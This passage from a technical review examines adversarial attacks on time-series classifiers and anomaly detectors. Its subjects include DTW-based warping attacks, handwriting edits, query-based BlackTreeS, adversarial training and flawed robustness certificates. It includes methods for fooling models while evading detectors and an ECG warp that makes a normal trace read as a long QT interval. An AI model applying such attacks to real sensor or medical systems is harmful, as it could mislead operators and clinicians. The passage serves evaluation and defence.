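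The finding shows that the limit is unsafe, but not that the attacks changed any labels. Suppose a series from another class is at distance 2 from the original, and the attack moves the original by 2 at right angles to the line between them. The altered series is then $\sqrt{2^2 + 2^2} \approx 2.83$ from the other series, further away than before. A tester should therefore also check whether the altered series has moved closer to other classes.

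It also matters how many pairs overlap and which classes they come from. Sitting and standing both produce nearly flat acceleration curves, so they could be very close even if walking and jogging were far apart. Belkhouja and colleagues give no such breakdown. Finding no overlap is also weak evidence, because a small dataset may lack sequences near the boundary between two classes.

They kept the budgets of the competing attacks, PGD and FGSM, below 1, partly out of the same concern that larger changes might give a series a different meaning. Their own attack, DTW-AR, had no comparable limit, so they guarded against changed labels only in the competing attacks.

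### Maps of the classes

The maps in which Belkhouja and colleagues found cleaner clusters under DTW come from multidimensional scaling. This method gives each series $i$ a point $p_i$ on the page and moves the points to make the distances on the page match the measured distances $d_{ij}$. A common version lowers

$$\sum_{i<j} \big(d_{ij} - \|p_i - p_j\|\big)^2.$$

Maps of the same dataset, SC, and a second one, Plane, under the $L_1$ and $L_\infty$ norms show considerable mixing between classes.

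Such a map always distorts some distances. For example, four series that are all the same distance apart cannot stay that way on a flat page, where at most three points can be equally far from one another. The error left after fitting indicates how far to trust the map, but the published maps come without it. They also show the original series rather than the altered ones, so readers cannot see where an attack has moved a series.

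DTW distances are especially hard to draw on a map because they can violate the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour. Let $d$ be the absolute difference, and take $A = (0,0,1)$, $B = (0,1,1)$ and $C = (2,2,2)$. The DTW distance from $A$ to $B$ is 0, since the two differ only in timing. The distance from $A$ to $C$ is $2+2+1 = 5$, but the distance from $B$ to $C$ is $2+1+1 = 4$. If $C$ belongs to another class, changing $A$ into $B$ moves it towards that class even though its DTW distance from the original is 0. Clear gaps between clusters of originals therefore give less protection than a map suggests.

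Belkhouja and colleagues cite the triangle inequality to explain why a vote among several DTW neighbours often does worse than the single nearest one. On Epilepsy, using five neighbours instead of one lowered the accuracy from 56% to 40%, and using ten lowered it to 32%. Pialla and colleagues used neighbours to check altered series automatically. A tester who wants to do the same should first measure how often the neighbours label real series correctly. On Epilepsy, they would be wrong so often that the check would be of little use.

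### Alignment paths that destroy the shape

DTW-AR chooses its alignment path at random, and some paths produce useless sequences. Take $X = (0,2,4,2,0)$ and a path that runs down one edge of the cost matrix and along another:

$$(1,1), (2,1), (3,1), (4,1), (5,1), (5,2), (5,3), (5,4), (5,5).$$

The path matches the first value of the altered series with all five values of $X$. The sum of squared differences for these matches is smallest when that first value is the mean of $X$, 1.6. The remaining four values match only the last value of $X$, which is 0. An attack that minimised the distance along this path would return $(1.6, 0, 0, 0, 0)$, which has no peak in the middle.

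Belkhouja and colleagues plot a similar failure, in which a path near the corners of the matrix produces a signal that no longer resembles the original. They therefore exclude paths that pass near the two corners furthest from the diagonal.

In the five-step example, a distance limit could also have excluded the extreme path, because the distance along it is 11.2. But a distance limit would miss a long delay across a flat stretch, because DTW without a window doesn't penalise it. Excluding extreme paths helps catch such delays because it works like a wide warping window.

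The excluded region seems to depend on the size of the matrix rather than on the signal. If so, the longest permitted delay, counted in steps, would be about 13 times as long on Heartbeat (405 steps) as on RacketSports (30 steps), though nothing about heart sounds makes longer delays harmless. It is safer to set the limit in seconds, based on how much timing varies between real recordings with the same label.

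### Judging an attack by the quantity it minimises

If an attack is designed to lower the DTW distance, a small DTW distance in its examples shows that the optimiser worked, but it is poor evidence that DTW was the right measure of meaning.

A better check measures something the attack was free to change:

| Attack | What it keeps small or unchanged | A more independent check |
|---|---|---|
| CW | Euclidean size of the change | Roughness of the curve |
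| DTW-AR | Distance along an alignment path | Peak heights and the intervals between events |
| TSA-STAT | Summary statistics | Order of the values |
| AITE | Most of the drawn line | Speed of the pen |

For each check, the tester computes the same quantity for the altered recordings and for many real recordings with the original label, then looks for altered recordings whose values fall outside the range of the real ones. A single attack may need several checks because it can change a recording in more than one way. DTW-AR, for instance, can add jitter as well as warp the timing.

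### Similarity scores for handwriting

Scores that compare the appearance of two sequences take only slightly more computation than distances. *Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing* draws each original and altered character as a 64-by-64-pixel greyscale picture and compares the pictures. Pixel distance adds up the differences between corresponding pixels, so moving a thin stroke sideways by one pixel produces a large distance even though the stroke looks the same.

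The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches of the two pictures. For patches $a$ and $b$ it is

$$SSIM(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + c_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + c_2)},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean brightness, $\sigma^2$ the variance and $\sigma_{ab}$ the covariance. The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero. The average over all patches is 1 for identical pictures and falls as their structure diverges.

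The table gives the SSIM scores for the three Unipen sets. The last column gives the scores for AITE edits placed by gradient magnitude rather than salience.

| Characters | CW | Best other additive attack | AITE | AITE, placed by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.760 | 0.577 | 0.746 | 0.849 |
| Capitals | 0.725 | 0.525 | 0.808 | 0.846 |
| Lower case | 0.775 | 0.627 | 0.809 | 0.855 |

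Tamura and colleagues claim that temporal editing looks more like the original than conventional noise. The claim holds against most of the additive attacks, but one of them, CW, scores slightly higher than AITE on digits. The other additive attacks have a budget of 0.1, which could let them move each point by about three pixels in each direction if the characters fill the picture, so their low scores are unsurprising.

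The gradient-based edits resemble the originals most closely on all three sets, but they fool the recognisers less often. A similarity score is therefore hard to interpret without the success rate. A tester comparing two attacks could plot success against similarity for several edit limits, or report similarity only for the successful examples.

AITE's scores also suggest more distortion than its description does. Insertions don't change the drawn line, so most of the drop from 1 to 0.746 on digits must come from deletions.

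More importantly, the pictures show only the line, not the points recorded along it. Two characters with the same line but completely different pen speeds produce the same picture and a perfect score. The comparison therefore can't detect implausible changes in timing, and timing is the main thing AITE changes.

A tester can check the pen's speed from the distances between successive points. If AITE inserts midpoints in the same interval three times in a row, the shortest step there shrinks to an eighth of its original length. Deleting a point from an evenly spaced straight stretch elsewhere doubles a step. The pen would then move 16 times faster in one place than in the other. The tester can compare that ratio with the ratios in real characters, if those were resampled in the same way.

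### What the sensor and the source allow

An altered sequence can look realistic and still be impossible. A household without solar panels can't have negative electricity use, and a digital sensor can't record values between its steps or beyond its range. Once someone has written down such rules, a program can check every example against them.

Time warps keep values in range but alter how fast they change. If $\gamma(t)$ is the position in the original signal that is read at time $t$, the slope of the altered signal is the original slope at that position times $\dot\gamma(t)$, so playing a stretch at double speed doubles its slope. The altered signal may then change faster than a temperature sensor that warms up slowly can respond.

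Accelerometers have a further problem. Suppose a hand follows the path $p(t)$ and then performs the same movement with new timing, $p(\gamma(t))$. Its acceleration becomes

$$\frac{d^2}{dt^2}\,p(\gamma(t)) = \ddot p(\gamma(t))\,\dot\gamma(t)^2 + \dot p(\gamma(t))\,\ddot\gamma(t).$$

Re-timing the acceleration curve gives only $\ddot p(\gamma(t))$. A person who moves twice as fast produces four times the acceleration, but the warped recording has the same peaks as before, closer together. For a 5% increase in speed the error is about 10%, which may be hard to distinguish from normal variation, but large warps of such data don't represent faster or slower people. To simulate those, the tester would have to remove gravity, rescale the acceleration by the formula and add gravity back.

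#### Dependence between channels

*Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* builds such rules into the attack. Two monitors record beam losses while a crystal rotates, one near the crystal and one at the absorber downstream. When the crystal is well aligned, losses usually fall at the first monitor and rise sharply at the second. Fluctuations in the beam, by contrast, affect both channels together. The allowed noise for channel $c$ at time $t$ is therefore

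$$\delta_{t,c} = \varepsilon^{com}_c\, u^{com}_t + \varepsilon^{ind}_c\, u^{ind}_{t,c},$$

where all the $u$ values lie between $-1$ and 1. The first term is shared between the channels and the second is independent. In the main experiment the limits were 0.10 for the shared part and 0.02 for the independent part, in units of each channel's standard deviation. The researchers based them on the noise in ordinary recordings.

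This structure makes the signs of alignment harder to fake. The shared part moves both channels together, so only the independent parts can change the gap between them, by at most $0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04$. An $L_\infty$ limit of 0.12 on each channel would allow a change of 0.24, six times as large.

#### Preprocessing that rules out some inputs

The system also rescales every window to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before classifying it, then adds zeros at the start to reach a length of 630. An attack that changes these prepared values directly can create inputs that no recording could produce. For example, the window $(-1, 1, -1, 1)$ has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but raising its last value to 1.1 changes the mean to 0.025, which no rescaled window can have. An attack can also put noise in the added zeros, where there is no signal.

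To find out how much this matters, the researchers ran an attack on the prepared values of 296 test windows and then checked each result in the complete system. The attack seemed to leave the classifier with an accuracy of only 9.5%, but after the check its accuracy was 76.7%. Only 69 of about 268 apparent successes passed the check, so roughly three quarters were invalid.

Even that check may have been too lenient, because its description covers the padding and the limit for each channel but not the rule that most of the noise must be shared. With the limits above, a tester could enforce that rule by requiring the changes in the two channels to differ by at most 0.04 at every time step.

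#### One time stamp, one value

*Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* states its consistency rule for overlapping windows formally. If the windows $x_n$ and $x_i$ contain the same time stamp $t$, at positions $l$ and $j$, their perturbations must satisfy

$$\delta_{n,l} = \delta_{i,j} = p_t.$$

With windows of 96 steps, one measurement can appear in 96 inputs. To choose a single $p_t$, the researchers add the gradients from every window that contains the measurement. If three windows have gradients of 3, $-1$ and $-1$, the sum is 1, so raising the value increases the total error.

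On a traffic forecasting task, BIM raised the squared error of the model TimesNet by 85.9% without the rule and by only 3.8% with it. The second figure exaggerates how much the rule weakens an attack, because the researchers had adapted BIM by picking one of the conflicting values for each time stamp at random, which discards most of what the attack has computed. Their own method, which sums the gradients, raised the error by 15.5% under the same rule. Even so, much of BIM's apparent strength seems to depend on contradictory changes.

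A consistent attack can still be infeasible in real time. The last window that contains time $t$ begins at $t$, covers 96 steps of input and predicts the next 96. The summed gradient therefore uses data from up to 191 steps after $t$. An attacker could have that data when tampering with stored records, but not when altering a live sensor.

The size limit in that paper allows each value to change by up to 10% of itself, so the allowed change depends on the scale's zero point. A temperature of 20 °C could move by 2 degrees, but the same temperature in kelvin, about 293, could move by 29. A limit based on the sensor's known error would avoid this problem.

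When a system rescales every window, as the collimator classifier does, the tester has to compare the raw signals, because the model's inputs can differ even when the recording is consistent. For example, a raw value of 5 becomes 2 in a window with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, but 0.5 in a window with mean 4 and standard deviation 2.

In the collimator study, operators look for trends across windows, so an isolated wrong output would probably matter less than a run of them. The researchers therefore also define a smooth attack as one in which the class probabilities change by less than a small threshold from one window to the next. The attack they demonstrated flipped the output across consecutive windows and lowered the probability of the correct class without sudden jumps. Its outputs would look like those of an ordinary scan, whereas erratic outputs could warn an operator that something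 was wrong.

### A heartbeat that passes the automatic checks

A time warp can satisfy all of these rules and still change the diagnosis. In a heart trace, the QT interval runs from the start of the large spike, which marks the contraction of the main chambers, to the end of the T wave, a gentler wave that follows. Flat stretches usually separate the T wave from the spike before it and from the next beat. A warp that lengthens the first stretch and shortens the second delays the T wave, and so lengthens the QT interval, without changing the wave's shape or the heart rate.

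Here is a simplified beat of one second, with a value every 50 milliseconds:

$$X = (10,0,0,0,0,1,3,1,0,0,0,0,0,0,0,0,0,1,0,0).$$

The QT interval covers the first eight steps, or 400 milliseconds. Adding two zeros before the T wave and removing two after it gives

$$Z = (10,0,0,0,0,0,0,1,3,1,0,0,0,0,0,0,0,1,0,0),$$

with a QT interval of 500 milliseconds. The squared Euclidean distance between the two is 20, but the DTW distance is 0. In a real trace, noise and slight slopes would make it a little larger.

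Doctors correct the QT interval for heart rate, but at one beat per second the usual correction leaves it unchanged. They commonly consider a corrected interval too long if it is above about 450 milliseconds in men or 460 in women, and they associate 500 or more with a high risk of dangerous rhythms. The warp has therefore turned a normal trace into one that needs attention. The altered trace is plausible because low blood calcium can lengthen the same flat stretch in a real patient.

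Whether this is an adversarial example depends on the classifier's task. If the model only separates normal rhythm from atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm, the correct label probably hasn't changed, and a changed output is an error. If the model has to detect a long QT interval, a changed output is correct, and counting it as a failure would wrongly penalise the model.

A warping window helps if it is narrow enough. In the example, the DTW distance is still 0 with a window of two steps but rises to 10 with a window of one. If a warp can move each event by up to $w$ in either direction, it can change the interval between two events by up to $2w$, because the first may move earlier and the second later. To keep a normal interval of 400 milliseconds below 450, $w$ has to be less than 25 milliseconds. A limit of 50 milliseconds would allow the interval to reach 500.

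The tester can also measure the QT interval before and after the attack. When experts can name the features that determine the label, such as this interval or the time between beats for a rhythm, measuring those features works better than any general distance. This check misses changes to features that nobody thought to measure.

### Asking people who can read the signal

Expert judgement is the most expensive check and the best test of whether an altered sequence keeps its label. Tamura and colleagues left it to future work, although handwriting is easy to check. Anyone who can read digits could label a few hundred altered ones in an afternoon, and the full Unipen digit test set has only 1,300 characters.

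Asking judges whether two traces look alike measures how noticeable the change is, and asking which of two is artificial measures plausibility. Neither question tests whether the label still applies. A cardiologist might consider the warped heartbeat genuine but diagnose a long QT interval. To test the label, judges should see each sequence alone, in random order and without the original, and choose from the same labels as the model.

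The set should also include unaltered sequences, because experts sometimes disagree with the recorded label on those too. If they agree with it on 95% of the originals and 90% of the altered versions, the attack accounts for only about 5 of the 10 points of disagreement on the latter. Some real sequences from the wrong class are also useful, because a judge who misses those is unlikely to notice when an attack has changed a sequence's class.

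The cardiologists' test in *ECGadv* came close to this design. But its traces came from only twelve originals, and several versions of one heartbeat are not independent evidence. If judges find no changed labels among $n$ independent originals, the 95% upper limit on the true rate of change is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For $n = 12$ this is about 22%, and getting it below 5% takes about 60 originals. The listening test for SMACK had the same weakness, since it used many judges and very few clips. Once a few competent judges agree, adding recordings usually helps more than adding judges.

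For some signals, nobody can reliably judge whether an altered sequence keeps its label. Few people could tell from an acceleration curve whether the person wearing the sensor was climbing or descending stairs, since the label comes from what the person was doing, not from reading the curve. The best substitute for a human judge is to record the variation the attack is meant to imitate. If the attack slows a movement by 20%, the tester can ask people to perform it 20% more slowly and compare those recordings with the altered ones. The collimator data is easier to check, because specialists labelled it by inspecting the scans and could label altered windows the same way.

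### Checklist

The tester can run these checks from top to bottom, removing failed sequences after each one, so that the experts review only those that passed every other check. It helps to report how many sequences each check removed. If one check removes nearly all of an attack's successes, the attack mostly exploited a gap in the rules rather than a weakness in the model.

| Check | Sign of failure |
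|---|---|
| Class overlap | Real sequences with other labels are closer to the original than the altered sequence is |
| Independent measure | The distance used by the attack is small, but roughness, peak height or speed is outside the range of real recordings |
| Alignment path | One step matches a long stretch of the other sequence, and a peak has vanished or moved too far |
| Sensor limits | Values or rates of change exceed what the device can record |
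| Complete system | The model's error disappears when the altered raw signal goes through the normal preprocessing |
| Channels | Channels that normally change together move apart by more than their independent noise allows |
| Overlapping windows | One time stamp has different raw values in different windows |
| Diagnostic features | An interval or height that defines the label has crossed its limit |
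| Expert labels | Judges reject the recorded label more often for altered sequences than for originals |

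## Measuring a model's robustness and improving it

An attack's success rate depends on which recordings the tester starts from and which results count as successes. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 recordings correctly. An attack changes its output on 60 of those 90, but only 36 of the 60 altered recordings pass the plausibility and label checks. The raw success rate is 60/90, or 67%, and the plausible success rate is 36/90, or 40%. Counting only the 36 plausible successes, the model's accuracy falls from 90% to 54%.

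The ten recordings that the model already misclassified don't belong in either rate, but the 24 rejected recordings stay in the denominator as failed attacks. Dropping the rejected recordings would give 36/66, or 55%, so an attack would score higher for producing implausible sequences.

The plausible rate may still be too low, because an attacker who built the checks into the search could have found acceptable examples for some of those 24 recordings. If the checks reject many examples, the tester should run the attack again with the checks as constraints before calling the model robust.

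### What a test should report

A targeted attack that misses its target may still cause an error, so one run can measure both targeted and untargeted success rates. If the attack tries all five wrong labels on each recording and the tester counts a success on any of them, the result is an untargeted rate with five attempts per recording, and the tester should report it that way.

Comparing attacks requires comparable budgets, which are hard to set when one limit is in seconds and another in millivolts. One solution is to give each attack the largest budget at which judges still accept, say, 95% of its sequences. The attacks should also have the same number of gradient steps or queries. A curve of success rate against budget is more useful than a single rate, because one attack may do better with a small budget and another with a large one.

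A tester who runs several attacks should also count the recordings on which at least one succeeds. Two attacks that each succeed on 40% of recordings could together succeed on 40% to 80%.

The model under test includes any resampling, filtering, alignment or rescaling. Some of these steps have no useful gradient, so a gradient attack may fail even though the system is easy to fool. Testers can check for this with an attack that uses only the system's outputs.

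### Testing a model through queries

*Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Time Series Classification* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents BlackTreeS, an attack that adds noise to only a few time steps.

1. Split the recording into four stretches. Raise all the values in one stretch by a small amount, query the model, and record how much the loss changes. Do the same for the other stretches.
2. Keep up to 20 stretches with the largest changes, split each into four, and repeat until every stretch is a single time step.
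3. At each selected step, change one channel at a time to estimate the gradient.
4. Update those values, and start another round if the model doesn't yet output the target label.

The tree search takes fewer queries than estimating every gradient separately. For a recording in the UWave dataset, which has 315 steps and 3 channels, separate estimates would take 945 queries per round. The tree search takes roughly $20 \times 4 \times \log_4 315 \approx 330$, plus 60 for the gradients at the selected steps. But it raises a whole stretch at once, so if raising one half increases the loss and raising the other half decreases it, the effects cancel and the search may skip an important stretch.

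Rival methods estimate the gradient by changing all the values at once in random directions and averaging the results. Ding and colleagues argue that this fails on non-convex models, and give the function $x_1x_2$ as an example. Its gradient is $(x_2, x_1)$, but the single direction $(1,-1)$ gives the estimate $(x_2 - x_1,\; x_1 - x_2)$. The direction $(1,1)$ gives $(x_1 + x_2,\; x_1 + x_2)$, and the average of the two estimates equals the gradient. A single direction produces the same kind of error on a linear function, so the more likely problem is that the rival methods used about 100 random directions for 945 values.

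A tester can reduce the number of queries needed by using a structured transformation. A time warp set by ten control points has only ten adjustable numbers, so about ten queries are enough to estimate the full gradient, however long the recording is.

#### Raw and undetected success

Ding and colleagues also ran each altered recording through an autoencoder, a network that compresses a recording and then reconstructs it. The autoencoder serves as a detector by flagging recordings it reconstructs badly. The table gives their results for targeted attacks on a CNN, converted from percentages into counts out of the 88 test recordings. The last column follows from the other two.

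| Attack | Reached the target label | Flagged by the detector | Reached the target and not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 38 | 84 | 0 to 4 |
| PGD | 51 | 84 | 0 to 4 |
| SPSA (queries) | 87 | 88 | 0 |
| AutoZOOM (queries) | 88 | 88 | 0 |
| BlackTreeS (queries) | 88 | 5 | 83 |

AutoZOOM and BlackTreeS both have a raw success rate of 100%. After the detector removes the examples it flags, the rate is 0% for AutoZOOM and 94.3% for BlackTreeS. The exact rate after detection is unknown for FGSM and PGD, because the detector seems to have been run on all 88 altered recordings, including those on which the attack failed. The evidence is that each model's detection rate on UWave corresponds to a whole number out of 88. A report should therefore give the number of examples that both fool the model and evade the detector, rather than separate percentages for success and detection.

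The success rates seem to cover all 88 recordings, including any the model had already misclassified. The detector tests only whether a recording resembles real data, so some of the 83 may no longer fit their original label.

The budgets may also differ. The stated limit is a change of 0.3 to any value, but the published algorithm clips only the gradient before each update, not the total change, so repeated updates could exceed the limit. PGD had the model's true gradients but reached the target on only 51 recordings, while AutoZOOM reached it on all 88 with estimated gradients. Since true gradients should help an attack, this suggests that PGD was poorly tuned.

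BlackTreeS succeeded only 26.1% and 27.3% of the time against the two recurrent networks. The choice of time steps matters even when the perturbation is noise. Choosing them at random instead of by tree search lowered the attack's average success rate over five models from 57.5% to 27.5% and raised the detection rate from 14.3% to 49.8%.

### Training on adversarial examples

Adversarial training looks for parameters $\theta$ that give a low loss on the worst altered version of each training sequence:

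$$\min_\theta \sum_{(X,y)} \; \max_{X' \in A(X)} J(\theta, X', y).$$

Here $A(X)$ is the set of sequences that the attack may produce from $X$. The label $y$ stays the same, so if the attack changes a sequence's meaning, the model learns a wrong label.

Belkhouja and colleagues added DTW-AR examples to the training data of their small CNN. They compared this with training on random warps, which they made by deleting random points from a recording and stretching the rest to the original length. The table shows accuracy in percent.

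| Dataset | No defence, clean data | Random-warp training, clean data | DTW-AR training, clean data | Random-warp training, DTW-AR examples | DTW-AR training, DTW-AR examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtrialFibrillation | 40 | 42 | 42 | 29 | 82 |
| Epilepsy | 95 | 90 | 98 | 26 | 96 |
| ERing | 94 | 90 | 96 | 43 | 99 |
| Heartbeat | 70 | 70 | 75 | 20 | 96 |
| RacketSports | 86 | 86 | 86 | 52 | 92 |

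DTW-AR training didn't lower accuracy on clean data for any of these datasets, and it raised accuracy on Heartbeat from 70% to 75%. Random warps gave little protection against DTW-AR, probably because they are so mild. Deleting a tenth of the points from a 405-step Heartbeat recording would typically shift its middle by only about three steps. DTW-AR can also change values in ways that no warp can.

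The paper reports no comparable accuracy for an undefended model on DTW-AR examples, so it is unclear whether random warps helped. In a related experiment, Belkhouja and colleagues kept only the examples that had fooled the original network, so its accuracy on them was necessarily zero.

A more serious problem with the same experiment is that the examples came from attacks on the original network, not the hardened one. A real attacker would run DTW-AR again on the hardened network and might find new weaknesses. The high scores therefore show only that the network resists old examples of an attack it was trained on. Belkhouja and colleagues report that it also resisted most examples from FGSM, PGD, and CW with Soft-DTW, but they selected the FGSM and PGD examples in the same way.

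Training a network against a strong attack doesn't necessarily give it the best resistance to ordinary variation in timing. In a small test on random warps, which the network hardened with DTW-AR hadn't been trained on, its accuracy was 3 to 6 points lower than on clean data. The network trained on random warps lost at most 3 points. On RacketSports, the DTW-AR network scored 80% on the warped data and the other network scored 83%.

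#### Why attacked data might be easier than clean data

On four of the five datasets, the hardened network was more accurate on attacked recordings than on clean ones, even though an attack shouldn't make recordings easier to classify. The difference was largest on AtrialFibrillation (82% on attacked recordings, 42% on clean ones) and Heartbeat (96% and 75%).

This could be because the attacked set came only from recordings that the original network had classified correctly, which would be the easier ones. On Heartbeat, the original network classified 70% of the test set correctly, and 96% of that is 67% of the whole test set, which is compatible with 75% overall.

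The attack may also reveal the correct label. Heartbeat has two labels, so an example altered to be classified as "abnormal" must have come from a normal recording. A network trained on such examples could learn to recognise traces of the attack and output the opposite of the label it targeted. To separate these explanations, a tester can compare accuracy on attacked and clean versions of the same recordings, then run a new attack on the hardened network. If the network has learned this shortcut, the new attack should expose it.

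#### Which examples to train on

In DTW-AR, the weight $\alpha_2$ rewards distance from the original along the diagonal path, and the network's robustness depended on which values were used in training. Training only with $\alpha_2 = 0$ worked about as well against other attacks, but the network still misclassified some DTW-AR examples. Using only positive values was worst, because training then included too few examples close to the original in Euclidean distance. Belkhouja and colleagues therefore varied $\alpha_2$ from 0 to 1. These results support training on varied examples, though $\alpha_2$ also affects the size of the changes.

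Belkhouja and Doppa report that training on TSA-STAT examples improves robustness, while training on norm-limited noise can lower accuracy on real data. They attribute the lower accuracy to the noise changing the examples' true labels. That is possible, but adversarial training can also lower accuracy when every label is right, because the model has to fit harder data. Having experts relabel some of the training examples would show which explanation is correct.

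The main obstacle to better training is the computing time needed to create new adversarial examples as the model changes. On RacketSports, where each recording has only 30 time steps, DTW-AR took more than three minutes on average to create one example, so running it after every update is impractical. A time warp with a few control points and a few gradient steps would be much faster. A tester should keep one family of transformations out of training and use it only for the final test.

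### A certificate for the mean

A robustness certificate covers every change within a stated distance, including those that no attack has found. Most certificates for large networks use randomised smoothing, which makes many randomly altered copies of an input, runs the model on each, and outputs the most common label or the median score. A small change to the input shifts the distribution of the copies only slightly, which limits how much the output can change.

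Belkhouja and Doppa apply this to the mean of each channel, one of the statistics that TSA-STAT holds steady. Their algorithm makes two sets of noisy copies. The noise in one set has a mean of zero, and in the other it has a mean of $\mu_P$ and the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. If the most common label differs between the sets, the algorithm declines to certify the recording. Otherwise, it takes the shares $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ of the two most common labels under the shifted noise and computes the largest permitted shift $\delta$:

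$$\delta^2 = \max_{\alpha \ne 1} \frac{2}{\alpha s}\left(-\ln\Big(1 - p_{(1)} - p_{(2)} + 2\big(\tfrac12(p_{(1)}^{1-\alpha} + p_{(2)}^{1-\alpha})\big)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}\Big)\right),$$

where $s$ is the sum of the entries of $\Sigma$. The expression in the large brackets is the smallest Rényi divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, at which another label could become the most common. With one channel, a variance of 1 and shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the formula gives a $\delta$ of about 1.03.

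The theorem concerns Gaussian noise with a shifted mean, which could represent a noisy sensor whose baseline has drifted. It doesn't imply Belkhouja and Doppa's much broader claim that the classifier gives the same label to every series whose channel means differ from the original's by at most $\delta$. Many UCR series have a mean of exactly 0, so under that claim, a certificate for one of them would mean the classifier gives them all the same label.

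The formula needs correction. It gives a smaller $\delta$ when the noise is larger, although more noise makes the two sets of copies harder to tell apart. The error comes from omitting a matrix inverse in the divergence between two Gaussians, and it has no effect when $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix. Also, if the noise is independent at each of $T$ time steps, the shift occurs $T$ times, so the correct bound is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{T}$.

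### Smoothing by deletion

Random deletion is better suited than Gaussian noise to defending against insert-and-delete attacks such as AITE. The system deletes each point with probability $q$, classifies what remains, and repeats this many times, so the classifier has to accept sequences of different lengths.

Suppose an attacker removes $k$ points from a sequence and inserts $k$ others. With probability $q^k$, random deletion also removes from the original all the points that the attacker removed. With the same probability, it removes from the altered sequence all the points that the attacker inserted. In both cases, only points common to the two sequences can remain, and the results have the same distribution. If $P(y)$ is the share of copies of the original with label $y$, and $P'(y)$ is the share for the altered sequence, then

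$$P'(y) \ge P(y) - (1 - q^k).$$

The label $y$ is certain to win if this value is above 0.5. With $P(y) = 0.99$, that requires $q^k > 0.51$. A deletion probability of 0.8 certifies the label against up to three rounds of AITE, since $0.8^3 = 0.512$, and a probability of 0.9 certifies it against up to six. In practice, the system estimates $P(y)$ from a sample and uses a lower confidence limit.

A 50-point pen stroke would have only about ten points left at $q = 0.8$ and five at $q = 0.9$. Few characters would still be recognisable 99% of the time, so the method is better suited to long, repetitive sequences. The certificate also counts a point as changed however small the change, so faint noise on every value would use up the whole budget.

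### A DTW certificate for anomaly detectors

Liu and colleagues present a robustness certificate for anomaly detectors that covers changes to the input up to a set DTW distance. They make 1,000 noisy copies of each window, remove some of the noise, and take the median of the detector's scores.

Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi$ the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If an altered window is within Euclidean distance $r$ of the original, its median score must lie between the $\Phi(-r/\sigma)$ and $\Phi(r/\sigma)$ quantiles of the original window's noisy scores. For $r = \sigma$, these are roughly the 16th and 84th percentiles. So if the 84th percentile is below the alarm threshold, no change of Euclidean length up to $\sigma$ can cause a false alarm.

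#### From Euclidean distance to DTW

The next step uses LB_Keogh, a quick lower bound on DTW with a warping window $w$. It surrounds the original $x$ with an envelope:

$$U_i = \max(x_{i-w}, \dots, x_{i+w}), \qquad L_i = \min(x_{i-w}, \dots, x_{i+w}).$$

DTW must match each altered value $x'_i$ with an original value in this range, so the two differ by at least the distance from $x'_i$ to the envelope. LB_Keogh is the square root of the sum of these squared distances. For the spike $(0,0,1,0,0)$ and a window of 1, the envelope's lower bound is 0 everywhere and its upper bound is $(0,1,1,1,0)$. Moving the spike one step keeps it inside the envelope, so LB_Keogh is 0.

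Let $e$ be the infimum of LB_Keogh over all series $x'$ whose Euclidean distance from $x$ is greater than $r$. Any series whose DTW distance from $x$ is below $e$ is therefore within Euclidean distance $r$ of $x$, where the smoothing certificate applies.

To calculate $e$, Liu and colleagues define the slack $\Delta_i$ as the furthest $x_i$ can move without leaving the envelope. They write $R$ for the Euclidean length of all the slacks together and $M$ for the largest one. If $r \le R$, an altered series can move further than $r$ inside the envelope, or only just outside it, so $e = 0$. Otherwise, they give

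$$e = \sqrt{M^2 + r^2 - R^2} - M.$$

#### An error in the formula

With four steps and a slack of 0.5 at each, $M = 0.5$ and $R = 1$. For $r = 1.5$, the formula gives $\sqrt{1.5} - 0.5 \approx 0.72$. But if every value moves by 0.75, the Euclidean distance is $\sqrt{4 \times 0.75^2} = 1.5$ and each value is only 0.25 outside the envelope, so LB_Keogh is $\sqrt{4 \times 0.25^2} = 0.5$.

The proof in the paper's appendix uses up the slack at every step and then puts all the remaining change on one step. Spreading that change is cheaper for the attacker. If $d$ is the list of distances outside the envelope, the triangle inequality gives $r \le R + \|d\|$, so the correct minimum is

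$$e = r - R.$$

The error can be much larger in longer windows. With 50 equal slacks, $R = 1$ and $r = 1.2$, the formula gives 0.54 and the correct value is 0.2.

The four-step example shows only that the proof fails, because LB_Keogh can be lower than the true DTW distance. A longer example shows that the guarantee fails too. Let $x$ alternate between 0 and 0.5 for ten steps, let $x'$ alternate between 0.75 and −0.25, and use a window of 1. The Euclidean distance is 2.372, but matching most values with a neighbouring step gives a DTW distance of at most 1.30. For $r = 2.37$, the formula certifies every series within a DTW distance of 1.33. This includes $x'$, which is just outside the Euclidean distance that smoothing covers. A detector whose score rises linearly in the direction from $x$ to $x'$, with its threshold at a distance of 2.37 from $x$, would raise an alarm on $x'$ despite the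 certificate.

The correction lowers the certified radii and the guaranteed accuracy and F1 scores that depend on them. The same windows still get a certificate, because both formulas are positive exactly when $r > R$.

Some of the reported radii are too large for another reason, which is that 1,000 copies can't support them. The evidence is strongest when all 1,000 scores fall on the same side of the threshold. Even then, it certifies only about the 99.3rd percentile at 99.9% confidence, because $0.993^{1000}$ is about 0.001. With the default $\sigma$ of 0.5, $r$ can therefore be at most about 1.23, and $e$ can't be larger than $r$. Yet the paper lists radii of up to 2.347 at this setting. The cause may be an extra term in its formula for the confidence level, which would let 1,000 agreeing scores support any percentile.

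#### What the experiments measured

Liu and colleagues used their DTW-AR attack on COUTA to compare the smoothed detector with an older smoothing defence designed for Euclidean distance. The table shows F1 scores, and the last column comes from a separate experiment.

| Dataset | Older smoothing, attacked | New smoothing, attacked | New smoothing, not attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSL | 0.672 | 0.784 | 0.706 |
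| SMD | 0.392 | 0.464 | 0.624 |
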